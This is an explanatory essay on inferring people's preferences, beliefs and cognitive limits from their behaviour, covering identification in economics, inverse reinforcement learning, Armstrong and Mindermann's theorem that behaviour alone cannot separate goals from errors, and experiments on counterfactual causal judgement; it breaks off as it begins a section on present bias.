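# Why people act as they do and what they would do otherwise: inferring preferences and cognitive limits from behaviour

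## Why the same behaviour can have several explanations

Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers all try to infer what people want from what they do. An economist uses purchases to estimate how much buyers value a product, a psychologist studies choices between gambles, and an engineer records a driver and programs a car to pursue the same aims. All three face the same difficulty, because a person's behaviour depends on what she wants, what she believes, and what she can notice, remember and work out. An observer sees none of these directly, and different combinations of them can lead to the same act.

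A woman who misses her evening Spanish class may have lost interest in Spanish, may think the term starts next week, or may have meant to go and forgotten. A teacher who wants her back should respond differently in each case, since a text message on the afternoon of the class would bring in a student who forgot but not one who had lost interest. People make guesses of this kind constantly, and they start young. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* describes earlier experiments in which ten-month-old infants judged how much an agent valued a goal from the slopes it was willing to climb. The infants could see the slopes, but the teacher cannot see whether the student forgot.

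Some vocabulary helps to distinguish the explanations. Utility is a number for how much a person wants an outcome; machine-learning researchers call it reward. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, trace the idea to the earliest formal theories of decision, in which a rational person assigns a utility to every possible outcome and, when unsure what will happen, picks the option with the highest expected utility. A belief is whatever she takes to be true of her situation, rightly or wrongly. Capacity covers what limits her ability to act on her utility, such as memory, attention, how far ahead she can plan and how precisely she chooses. Her policy is the rule that specifies her action, or the probability of each action, in every situation.

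*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) connects these pieces with a planner, which is the process that turns what a person wants into what she does, including any errors she makes. Given her utilities, beliefs and limits, the planner predicts her behaviour. The inverse problem is to infer those utilities, beliefs and limits from the behaviour. The paper also treats forming beliefs from observations and choosing actions from beliefs as separate steps, because a person can go wrong at either. For example, the student who misread the calendar went wrong at the first step and now accurately remembers the wrong date.

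To answer a why-question, such as "Did she stay away because she was bored?", an observer has to attribute behaviour to particular utilities, beliefs or capacities. To answer a what-if question, such as "Would she come if the school sent a text?", the observer has to predict behaviour after a specified change. The observer often needs to answer the why-question first, but not always.

### Two kinds of what-if question

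It is harder to work out what a particular person would have done on a past occasion than to predict the effect of a future change. For example, a school can more easily predict how many students will come next term if it sends reminders than tell whether one student would have come last Tuesday if she had received one.

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of what econometricians mean by identification, uses a notation for experiments that shows the difference. Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and nobody ever observes both. Suppose the school flips a coin for each student to decide who gets a text, and 60% of those who get one attend, compared with 40% of those who don't. The coin makes the groups comparable, so the text raises attendance by 20 percentage points on average. The school can use that figure next term without knowing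 students' motives, provided next term's students are like this term's.

The share of students who came only because of the text could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. It is 20% if everybody who would have come anyway still comes. It is 60% if the text irritates all the students who would have come unprompted, so that they stay at home, and brings in all the others. The second case is implausible, but it fits the attendance figures exactly. For a student who got the text and came, the probability that she would otherwise have stayed away is therefore between one third and one. To get a single number, the school has to assume something, for instance that a reminder never puts anyone off, which gives one third. The experiment cannot confirm this assumption, because that would require seeing the same student on the same evening both with and without the text.

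### What unlimited data would settle

Lewbel describes identification with a thought experiment in which we have unlimited data of whatever type is available. The quantity of interest is identifiable if those data would determine it uniquely.

Let θ stand for a complete candidate explanation (a utility function, a set of beliefs and a set of limits), and let P(θ) be the probability distribution over data that it predicts. Two explanations θ₁ and θ₂ are observationally equivalent if they predict the same distribution, so that P(θ₁) = P(θ₂). The explanation is identifiable if no two different explanations are observationally equivalent.

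Data can limit a quantity to a range without determining its exact value. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) defines the identified set as all the explanations that imply the same distribution of data. If this set has several members but still excludes some possibilities, the quantity is partially identified. In Lewbel's example, surveys record only the share of their budgets that consumers spend on food. If the average is 30%, the average share they spend on clothing must lie between 0 and 70%, and more food surveys will never narrow that range.

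The most useful version of the definition for what-if questions comes from *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021), which defines identification for any function of θ as well as for θ itself. A function is identifiable if observationally equivalent explanations always give it the same value. A what-if prediction is a function of θ because it takes an explanation and returns, say, a probability. So a what-if question can have a definite answer even when the why-question has none, as long as every explanation consistent with the data gives the same prediction.

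### A worked example: precision and the value gap

A woman chooses between two lunches, A and B, every working day. Let d be the value gap in euros, that is, how much more A is worth to her than B. Let k be her precision of choice, which is always positive. A standard formula for noisy choice is

P(she chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·d)).

She is about equally likely to take either lunch when k is near zero, and she almost always takes the one she values more when k is very large.

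Suppose someone picks A over B 88% of the time. She may value A only €1 more than B but choose carefully, so d = 1 and k = 2. Or she may value A €2 more but be distracted, so d = 2 and k = 1. The probability that she picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−k·d)), which is 0.88 in both cases because k·d = 2. Infinitely many other pairs give the same probability, such as k = 4 and d = 0.5.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) gives a short general proof that, for this type of formula, multiplying all utilities by a positive number and dividing the precision by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The same problem arises in games. According to *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), an analyst who assumes the wrong noise level for the players will recover rewards on the wrong scale.

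The two accounts nonetheless agree about some changes and disagree about others.

| Change | Mild taste, steady hand (k = 2, d = 1) | Strong taste, unsteady hand (k = 1, d = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% choose A | 88% choose A |
| B becomes €1 better | 50% | 73% |
| B becomes €2 better | 12% | 50% |
| Precision doubles | 98% | 98% |
| Precision halves | 73% | 73% |

To predict the effect of improving B by €1, the canteen needs to know which account is true, because the extra euro would close a €1 gap but only half of a €2 gap. It doesn't need to know this to predict the effect of a quieter queue that doubles her precision, k. Under either account, doubling k raises the product of k and the gap from 2 to 4, so she would choose the option she prefers 98% of the time.

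All the pairs that fit her behaviour give the same prediction if a change affects them in the same way, whether the change is to capacity or to value. Raising precision by one unit, instead of doubling it, affects them differently. The product becomes 3 (95%) for the steady hand and 4 (98%) for the unsteady one. If she does not choose according to the formula at all, agreement between the two columns does not guarantee that the prediction is right.

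She chooses A more than half the time, so d must be positive, which means she prefers A. Only the strength of her preference is unknown. If we know nothing about her precision, k, we can predict only that she would choose A less than 88% of the time if B were better. If other evidence puts k between 1 and 2, the figure is between 50% and 73%, which may be good enough for ordering lunches.

Analysts often remove the ambiguity by assumption. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit*, a set of university lecture slides, sets the precision parameter to 1 and warns that a parameter can exist without being identifiable. Fixing the scale is harmless when utility has no units of its own. Lewbel's test is whether choosing a different scale changes anything of interest. Here it does, because d is in euros. Setting k to 1 means assuming that A is worth €2 more, which leads to a prediction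 of 73% for the improved B, when the true figure may be 50%.

It is better to collect a different kind of data. Lewbel notes that in studies of what people are willing to pay, money provides the missing scale, because varying the price shows how much choice responds to a known number of euros. The canteen could attach a €1 voucher to B for a few weeks. If she then chooses A half the time, k is 2; if she chooses it 73% of the time, k is 1. This works as long as she notices the voucher and values it at a euro; if she overlooks half the vouchers, she will seem less precise than she is.

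Even the voucher would not settle what she would have done differently on a particular day, because different explanations of her inconsistency can fit the same record of choices. Suppose the voucher weeks have shown that she has the mild taste and the steady hand, and that she took A last Tuesday. Would she have taken it if B had been €1 better? If her inconsistency comes from random slips that could have gone differently, the probability is 50%, as in the table. If it comes from passing moods, her choice of A is evidence about her mood on Tuesday. She takes A on 88 days out of 100, and on 50 of those her mood favours A strongly enough that she would still take it if B were €1 better, so the probability is 50 out of 88, or 57%.

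### Too little data is a different problem

Collecting more of the same observations would help the canteen estimate the product k·d, but not separate k from d. After 100 lunches it can place the product between roughly 1.5 and 2.8, and after 10,000 between about 1.94 and 2.05. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, put identification before statistics for this reason. The study of identification starts from the assumption that the analyst knows the exact distribution of the data. If a quantity is not identifiable even then, no sample will give a consistent estimate of it.

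Starting with a distribution of assumptions, in which every candidate pair has a weight for how plausible it seems, does not solve the problem either. Florens and Simoni explain that the data shift weight towards pairs whose product is about 2, but the relative weights among pairs with the same product stay as the analyst set them. Simulating behaviour under many assumptions at once can still give useful predictions, but it cannot establish that a prior opinion about her motives is correct.

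More data can sometimes help to tell explanations apart. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, studied why people with anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure common in depression, respond less to rewards. Such people might value a reward less, or might learn from it more slowly. Participants saw a face with a long or a short mouth for a tenth of a second and reported which it was. A correct answer earned a reward 75% of the time for one mouth and 30% for the other, so participants could earn more by favouring the better-rewarded answer when in doubt. In the model, the expected reward Q changes after each trial to Q + ε(ρr − Q), where r is 1 if a reward came and 0 if not, ρ is what the reward is worth to the person, and ε is the person's learning rate. Lowering either ρ or ε weakens the drift towards the better-rewarded answer, and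 the results look much alike over three blocks of 100 trials.

How much a person values the reward (ρ) determines the level at which their expectation settles, and the learning rate (ε) determines how fast it gets there. The two effects can be separated in principle, but doing so is hard in practice, so Huys and colleagues pooled 392 sessions from 313 people. Depression and anhedonia were mostly associated with a lower ρ, while a low dose of the drug pramipexole mostly affected ε.

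That result has the same ambiguity as the lunch example. The model has no separate term for precision, and adding one would only rescale ρ and two parameters the model already leaves free, the starting expectation and the weight on the instructions. No number of sessions could therefore distinguish a patient who cares less about the reward from one who chooses more noisily. Robinson and Chase (2017), in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, list ten features of a learning model that could be altered in anhedonia, and they count the work of Huys and colleagues as evidence for noisier choice. The wider evidence on noise is mixed. *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning* cites a meta-analysis by Pike and Robinson that found noisier choice in patients when it combined the studies in the conventional way, but not in a simulated version of the analysis.

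### How the question arose

Economists noticed the identification problem in studying markets before they noticed it in studying how people think. Lewbel credits Philip Wright with first recognising it, in 1915. Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand.

Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, which he developed from 1938 onwards, treats purchases as the evidence for what people want. According to Lewbel's summary of results by Samuelson and his successors, a complete record of how a shopper's purchases respond to prices and income can show which bundles of goods she ranks equally, but not how much utility any bundle gives her. This inference depends on the assumption that she always picks the best bundle she can afford.

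Herbert Simon attacked that assumption in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He argued that people lack the information and computing power to find the best option, so they settle for one that is good enough. From the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented how people's decisions depart from the rational model. Ho and Griffiths think the long list of biases that followed made the account more accurate but less general, because it is hard to know which bias will dominate in a new situation. They favour a newer approach, resource rationality, in which people maximise utility given the time and effort thinking takes and the limits of their minds. Behaviour then depends on cognitive capacity as well as utility, so the same act has more possible explanations.

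In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), the machine-learning researchers Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked how a computer could recover a reward function from the behaviour of someone acting optimally. They saw that the answer is not unique, because any behaviour is optimal if every outcome is worth zero. Sequences of choices add further ambiguity. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the policy does not change when a change in rewards raises the appeal of every action in a situation by the same amount, though some predictions in dynamic choice models also stay the same. Jarrett and colleagues observed in 2021 that most work in the field assumed the person was ideal or close to it. An earlier proof had established that without this assumption or a replacement, behaviour alone cannot separate goals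 from errors, so some normative assumption about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake has to come from outside the data.

A reader of any such study can ask which explanations compete, which what-if answers depend on the choice between them, and what further data would decide between them. Kops and colleagues give the example of a government considering a measure that would widen the range of products in shops. Some shoppers may compare everything on the shelf, others may look at only a few items, and others may simply buy what they bought last time. A forecast of sales from the wider range has to account for these differences, because shoppers who buy out of habit will walk past the new products, whereas a forecast of next month's sales from an unchanged shelf can ignore them if the mix of shoppers stays the same. Total sales from a single occasion may not be enough to distinguish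 the groups, but Kops and colleagues show that observing choices on several occasions makes it easier to recover both how many shoppers are of each type and how each type chooses.

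## A proof that behaviour alone does not separate goals from errors

In the lunch example, a voucher could separate precision from preference because the canteen assumed a formula for how people choose, with only two unknown numbers. Real people also forget things, misjudge probabilities and stick to bad habits, in patterns that a single number for precision cannot capture.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; presented at NeurIPS in 2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded that an observer can learn nothing about a person's goals from her behaviour without assuming something about how well she pursues them. They also argued that preferring simple explanations would not solve this problem. The question has practical importance because engineers who want a machine to help people often program it to infer a reward function from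 what people do.

### Splitting a policy in two

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). Her reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which here means one definite action for every situation. The pair is compatible with her behaviour when p(R) = π, where π is the policy she follows.

The observer has an unrealistically easy job in this setup. He understands how her world works and knows her entire policy, so he can predict what she will do in any situation and would learn nothing by watching her for longer. He only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

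Suppose a woman leaves her umbrella at home when she goes to work on clear mornings. On wet mornings she takes it if she has time, but goes without it if she is late. Most people would say that she wants to stay dry, doesn't want to carry an umbrella when she doesn't need it, and forgets it when she rushes.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward function. For example, the woman may want to be soaked but have a planner that ignores what she wants and always produces the umbrella routine. This fits everything she does. The second half of the theorem states that if a planner can produce π, then some reward function makes it do so, which is true by the definition of "can produce".

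Her behaviour therefore excludes no reward function. Her goals are not even partially identified, because the identified set contains every goal she could have.

Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this ambiguity from the milder ones that remain even for a fully rational person. Rescaling all her rewards does not change how she ranks outcomes, and an observer can narrow down rewards that differ in more than scale by watching her in enough different environments. Watching her in more environments does not reduce the ambiguity in Theorem 1, because the observer already knows what she would do in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this ambiguity to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is without a further premise.

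### Why the observer cannot just play safe

An observer who wants to help her might look for a course of action that works tolerably well whatever she wants. The usual measure of failure is regret, which is the most reward she could have had minus the reward she gets. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies machines that receive a possibly false reward signal, and its result limits how well this approach can work. Whatever the observer does, some reward function makes his regret at least half of the largest regret that anyone could incur.

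The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and an outcome worth r under the original is worth 1 − r under the mirror image. Over t steps, the totals that any course of action earns under the two functions add up to t. Under the original, let M be the best total the person could get, m the worst, and G the total she gets from the helper's actions. The helper's regret is then M − G. Under the mirror image, the best possible total is t − m and she gets t − G, so his regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the original function that makes M − m as large as possible gives the result.

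Suppose the helper packs her bag on each of ten wet days, and each day is worth 1 point if the bag suits her wishes and 0 if it doesn't. If he packs the umbrella on seven days, he loses 3 points if she likes to be dry and 7 if she likes to be wet. Packing it on five days is the safest choice, and he then loses half of the ten points either way. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar bound on the share of attainable value that a policy loses in the worst case, provided the candidate reward functions are varied enough.

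Everitt and colleagues did not find their own result surprising, because a signal that can be wrong in any way has no connection with the true reward. The same goes for Theorem 1, since if the planner can be anything, what the woman does has no connection with what she wants. In the reports published by NeurIPS (2018), an anonymous reviewer thought this part of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft added little to the earlier theorem and advised them to emphasise simplicity instead.

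Results of this type, known as "no free lunch" theorems, show that no method does well on every conceivable problem. Researchers generally get around them by giving more weight to simple explanations. The explanation that the woman longs to be soaked but carries an umbrella anyway seems contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, to rule it out.

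### Five explanations of one habit

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations that fit any policy and are useless to anyone who wants to help. They call these degenerate pairs.

In the umbrella example, the first pair combines a reward of zero for everything with the indifferent planner, which returns her routine regardless of the reward. This pair accounts for her behaviour without giving her any preferences.

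The greedy planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. If the reward function gives 1 to whatever she actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else, this planner reproduces her policy exactly. On this account, she leaves the umbrella behind on wet mornings when she is late because she wants to leave it behind on those mornings.

The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. If each action she takes has a reward of −1 and the alternative has a reward of 0, this planner also reproduces her policy, but it implies that she takes each action because she dislikes it.

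We can alter the sensible explanation in a similar way. We reverse the sign of every reward, so that she wants to be wet on wet mornings and burdened on clear ones, and replace her planner with one that treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign. The two reversals cancel out, so the predicted behaviour is unchanged.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What she would do if she chose perfectly |
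|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | The umbrella on wet mornings only | Well when she has time; goes without it when late | Take it on every wet morning |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By fixed routine | Anything, since all choices are equally good |
| Greedy | Exactly what she does now | Picks what she wants most | The same as now |
| Anti-greedy | The opposite of what she does now | Picks what she wants least | The opposite of what she does now |
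| Sensible, with signs reversed | The umbrella on clear mornings only | Badly when she has time; goes without it when late | Take it on clear mornings only |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour on every morning in her policy. The last column covers a different kind of what-if question, namely what she would do if she wanted the same things but had a planner that always got her the most reward. Here the explanations disagree completely, so even someone who knew her policy perfectly could not tell from it what she would do with a better memory.

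If her policy already included some mornings on which a friend reminded her about the umbrella, the observer would know how she responds to reminders, regardless of what she wants. He still could not tell whether the reminder had corrected a mistake or caused one.

### Why simpler explanations are not safer

Applying Occam's razor requires a measure of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing being measured.

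Suppose the shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit the woman's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. Running that program and applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "ignore the reward and return this policy" together with "the reward is always zero". If these instructions take 20 bits, the degenerate pair needs at most 1,020 bits. The same method works for any shortest pair, so there is always a degenerate pair close to the minimum length.

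The number of bits the extra instructions take depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes all complexities by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be enormous. For example, a language could use the single symbol 0 for the sensible explanation and need millions of symbols for every other explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann set a condition that excludes such languages. They list a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function, turning a policy into a planner, and reversing the signs of both parts of a pair. A language is c-reasonable if the transformations they build from these operations never lengthen the shortest program for a pair by more than c.

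By the argument above, all three degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest compatible pair in a c-reasonable language (Proposition 7). Reversing the signs of both parts of a pair adds at most c to the program length, and reversing them again restores the original, so the two program lengths differ by at most c (Proposition 8). Describing the woman as liking to be dry and usually planning well is therefore about as simple as describing her as liking to be wet and usually planning badly.

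The dependence on language is a weakness, but a limited one. The NeurIPS reviewer objected that a corresponding constant in the draft could be large and asked for an upper limit. The final paper gives no such limit and relies on intuition about the size of c. Still, the basic operations all take only a few lines in ordinary programming languages. For example, picking the action with the highest reward takes a short loop, and reversing a sign takes one character.

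A bigger problem is that two explanations can be about equally simple without being about equally probable. The standard way to turn simplicity into probability halves an explanation's starting weight for each extra bit, so an explanation 20 bits longer starts with about a millionth of the weight. The propositions allow gaps of that size, so they do not prove that an observer who applied Occam's razor in this way would take the reversed explanation seriously. But they show that any advantage for the sensible explanation would depend on details of the programming language. A language with a shorter command for "pick the lowest" than for "pick the highest" might favour the wrong explanation. More data would not correct this, since both explanations predict the same behaviour.

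Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs remain close to the minimum when the measure also counts a program's running time, provided planners can read the code that computes the rewards. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the indifferent explanation, in which the reward is always zero. Requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy one. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but would leave the problem of mixtures, such as a woman who is indifferent on some mornings and greedy on others.

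### The step without a proof

Propositions 7 and 8 do not rule out that the sensible explanation is itself the simplest. If it were, even by only a few bits, Occam's razor would select it. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is unlikely, but they offer their view as a conjecture (Conjecture 9), supported by informal arguments.

A sensible explanation has to contain a great deal of information about errors. In experiments on anchoring, people first thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and those digits then influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper's goals and mistakes has to specify how large this effect is for each product. The degenerate explanations contain none of this detail, because they imply that she never makes a mistake or that she always makes the worst possible one.

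Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about which behaviour reflects goals and which reflects errors. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that if the split between goals and errors depends on who makes it, it must contain information that is not in the policy. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make the split and have not found one.

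This does not settle the matter, because an explanation can be very complicated and still be the simplest one available if the behaviour itself is complicated. The relevant comparison is with the shortest program that produces the woman's policy by any means. If human brains work with something like goals and plans, as they may well do, that program might have to represent them. A degenerate pair would then be a little longer, because it would need to work out her policy from those goals and plans before discarding them.

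Physics offers a parallel. The theory that "everything happens exactly as it does happen" fits all observations, and anyone who knew the true laws could write it out in full with little added complexity. Physicists rarely worry about this. They haven't found a complete theory either, after centuries of trying, and few people take this as evidence that a preference for simplicity has misled them. The parallel is imperfect, because physicists don't also have to work out which part of what they observe is a mistake, but it weakens the argument from past failure.

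The NeurIPS reviewer also doubted this step and called the draft's assumption strong and unjustified, but found the authors' reply convincing and raised the paper's score. The conjecture has not been proved, but it is plausible, particularly because the simplest account of a brain might contain a dozen components, none of them a planner or a reward function, and people would then have to argue about which ones count as goals.

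### Prediction, advice and the whole policy

Degenerate explanations do no harm when the only aim is to predict behaviour that a person's known policy already covers. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, compares them to a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity requires, which an engineer could still use to calculate orbits correctly. Preferences are different because people act on what they infer about them. A comment on the post gives the example of somebody who drinks coffee and avoids heroin. Perhaps she would rather drink less coffee but can't wake up without it, or perhaps avoiding heroin is her mistake, given how much people who try it seem to want more. With a suitable account of her irrationality, each theory predicts what she does now, but they would lead a helper to do very different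 things.

*Preferences as an instinctive stance* draws the same distinction by contrasting its aim with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's. Dennett's "intentional stance" means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires to predict its behaviour, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann want to find out what people prefer to satisfy those preferences.

The proof assumes that the observer knows the woman's whole policy. This makes the proof stronger, since knowing less could only add to the ambiguity, but it also makes prediction look easier than it is. An observer who watches her for a month may never see a morning that is both wet and late, so he will have to extrapolate to predict what she would do on one.

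Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied this kind of extrapolation for AI systems. They assumed that the system always chooses what its internal model of the world ranks highest, and that this model is right about the effects of each decision in the environment where observers have watched the system. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and its patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. They constructed two models that fit all the earlier data. Under one, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%, so the system would choose treatment 1. Under the other, treatment 1 succeeds for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so it would choose treatment 0. The data restrict the advantage of treatment 1 to between −40 and +80 percentage points,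 but this range includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

This ambiguity concerns beliefs rather than goals, and it arises even though the system pursues its goal without error. Someone who watches a real person in a few situations faces both this ambiguity and the one in Theorem 1.

### What later work has added

Later papers have mostly accepted the theorem and tried to say when it applies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as a result about learning the reward function and the model of behaviour together from a single stream of data. On that reading, an observer can avoid the problem by using a different kind of data or by fixing part of the model in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn the planner from data but had to assume something like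 near-optimal planning to rule out the reversed reward.

Even an observer who knows exactly how an inconsistent person plans may be unable to tell what she would do if she were consistent. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies people whose way of discounting delayed rewards can make them change their minds as time passes. The paper shows that even with known models of how such people plan and infinite data, the observer in general cannot recover the reward function well enough to compute the right policy under another form of discounting.

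Economists and machine-learning researchers already make additional assumptions routinely, though they choose different ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the fields' different aims. One assumption the paper describes as strong is rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about what will happen next match the true probabilities. An economist who assumes this can estimate people's beliefs from records of what happened. But if the woman with the umbrella is wrong about how often it rains, the economist will attribute the effects of her mistake to her tastes.

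Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches her decisions as well as what she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and must call or fold against Bob. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals require opposite outcomes, but both lead her to call.

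If Alice were a computer program, the observer could read her code. She is after money if the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, and after Bob if the code estimates it from his manner and calls when it is below half. This works only if the part of the code labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. With a human Alice, the observer would have to establish what patterns of brain activity represent, which is hard. He could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards. Most people would find that convincing, but they would be relying on ordinary assumptions about what players want and how well they play.

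### How ordinary observers manage

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, even though the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. They propose that this is possible because people share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour, which are the normative assumptions mentioned in the previous section. Some are about which goals are likely, for instance that hardly anyone wants to be soaked on the way to work. Others are about what counts as roughly rational, for instance that hurried people forget things.

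Asking the woman requires such assumptions too. If she says "I forgot it", her words are one more piece of behaviour, and somebody who believes her assumes that she is honest and understands her own motives. An observer might also reason from his own mind, but then he assumes that hers works in a similar way.

The infants who judged how much an agent valued a goal from the slopes it would climb also had to assume that climbing is a cost. If that cost is c, an agent that climbs must value the goal at more than c, and an agent that refuses must value it at less. But an agent that enjoys steep slopes may climb one without caring what is at the top. The psychologists Julian Jara-Ettinger, Laura Schulz and Joshua Tenenbaum have developed this kind of reasoning into a theory they call the naive utility calculus, in which observers expect other people to choose whatever brings the most reward after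 subtracting the cost of getting it.

Observers also have to decide which of several causes best explains what happened. Psychologists long believed that people blame character too readily and overlook circumstances, a tendency they named the fundamental attribution error. Brockbank, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Without his cookies, he's just a monster*, cite a meta-analysis of 173 studies that found mixed evidence for it. They propose that people choose between explanations by counterfactual simulation, in which they imagine the event with one cause changed and judge that the cause mattered if the outcome would have been different.

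The idea comes from research on physical events. Tobias Gerstenberg, one of the paper's authors, and his collaborators had found that a simulation of moving objects with some random error could predict people's judgements about what caused what, as well as their eye movements. In 2023, Sarah Wu and colleagues extended the approach to responsibility and blame by simulating how a person would have acted in other circumstances.

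Brockbank and colleagues showed 150 adults animations of two farmers, Hope and Prudence, collecting berries on a 10-by-10 grid. Each grid had ten trees with between one and nine berries each, and a farmer could take only ten steps. About a quarter of the trees were "mystery trees" whose berries neither the farmer nor the participant could count in advance. Hope expected eight berries from every mystery tree, and Prudence expected two. They started from one of two opposite corners, and a harvest of at least 20 berries counted as a success.

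Participants predicted the farmers' routes in six practice rounds, with 76% accuracy, and then watched 20 harvests. Five groups of 30 each answered a different question. The first group judged whether the outcome would have changed if the farmer had started from the other corner, and the second judged whether it would have changed if the farmer had been as optimistic or pessimistic as the other farmer. The third judged how far the starting corner had caused the outcome, and the fourth judged how far the farmer's optimism or pessimism had caused it. The fifth weighed the two causes against each other.

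For each harvest, the computer model sampled 1,000 routes that the farmer might have taken with one cause changed, and counted how often success became failure or the reverse. The table gives correlations across the 20 harvests, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Comparison | Starting corner | Farmer's outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and people's what-if answers | 0.82 | 0.37 (not statistically significant) |
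| People's what-if answers and their causal judgements | 0.79 | 0.61 |

The second row supports the general idea, since participants tended to call something a cause when a separate group thought that changing it would have changed the outcome. The judgements of the two causes also predicted very well how the last group weighed one against the other (0.87). The evidence that people arrive at such answers by simulation is weaker. Brockbank and colleagues compared the what-if answers with simple rules of thumb, such as counting the berries close to the starting corner. The rules of thumb predicted the causal judgements better overall, but the what-if answers were the better fit for most individual participants (20 out of 30 for outlook and 22 out of 30 for the starting corner).

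The experiment also left out the difficulty that Theorem 1 is about. The instructions told participants that both farmers wanted as many berries as possible and differed only in what they expected from mystery trees. Without that information, Hope's behaviour would have been ambiguous. Suppose she passes a tree with six visible berries to reach a mystery tree at the same distance. She may expect eight berries there. She may instead correctly expect five on average, but enjoy surprises enough to give up at least one berry for a surprise. The instructions ruled out the second explanation, so participants did not have to choose between the two.

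The results also show why agreement between observers is poor evidence that they are right. When Brockbank and colleagues randomly split each group in half, the two halves' average answers correlated closely (0.93 for the what-if question about the starting corner and 0.87 for the one about outlook). Yet the shared answers about outlook had little relation to a simulation that used the farmers' actual expectations. The simulation can't be treated as the correct answer, because the researchers adjusted three of its settings to fit participants' responses. But if it is roughly correct, participants largely agreed on wrong answers, even though they had been told what the farmers wanted and had practised predicting their routes.

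## Work finished at the last minute: impatience or varying costs

Armstrong and Mindermann placed no limits on the planner, which is why behaviour ruled nothing out. Economists who study delay assume a much narrower planner, in which people weigh the costs and benefits of acting now against those of acting later, and two or three numbers describe how they do it. A record of when people finish their work may not reveal those numbers. Someone who does her tax return on the last evening may have put it off because it was unpleasant, or she may have sensibly waited for a free evening that never came. Some researchers have nevertheless drawn conclusions from timing. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) cites a study that classed people as procrastinators if they chose a health plan close to the deadline.

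### Present bias

Present bias means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now, compared with all later ones. In the usual model, a person on day t values a series of daily utilities u as

u(t) + β·[δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + …].

The number δ measures ordinary patience, and it shrinks the weight of future costs and benefits by the same proportion for each day of delay. Over a few days it is close to 1, so the examples below set it to 1. β multiplies every cost and benefit that comes after today. Someone with a β of 1 has no present bias. For someone with a β of 0.7, a cost tomorrow feels 70% as large as the same cost today.

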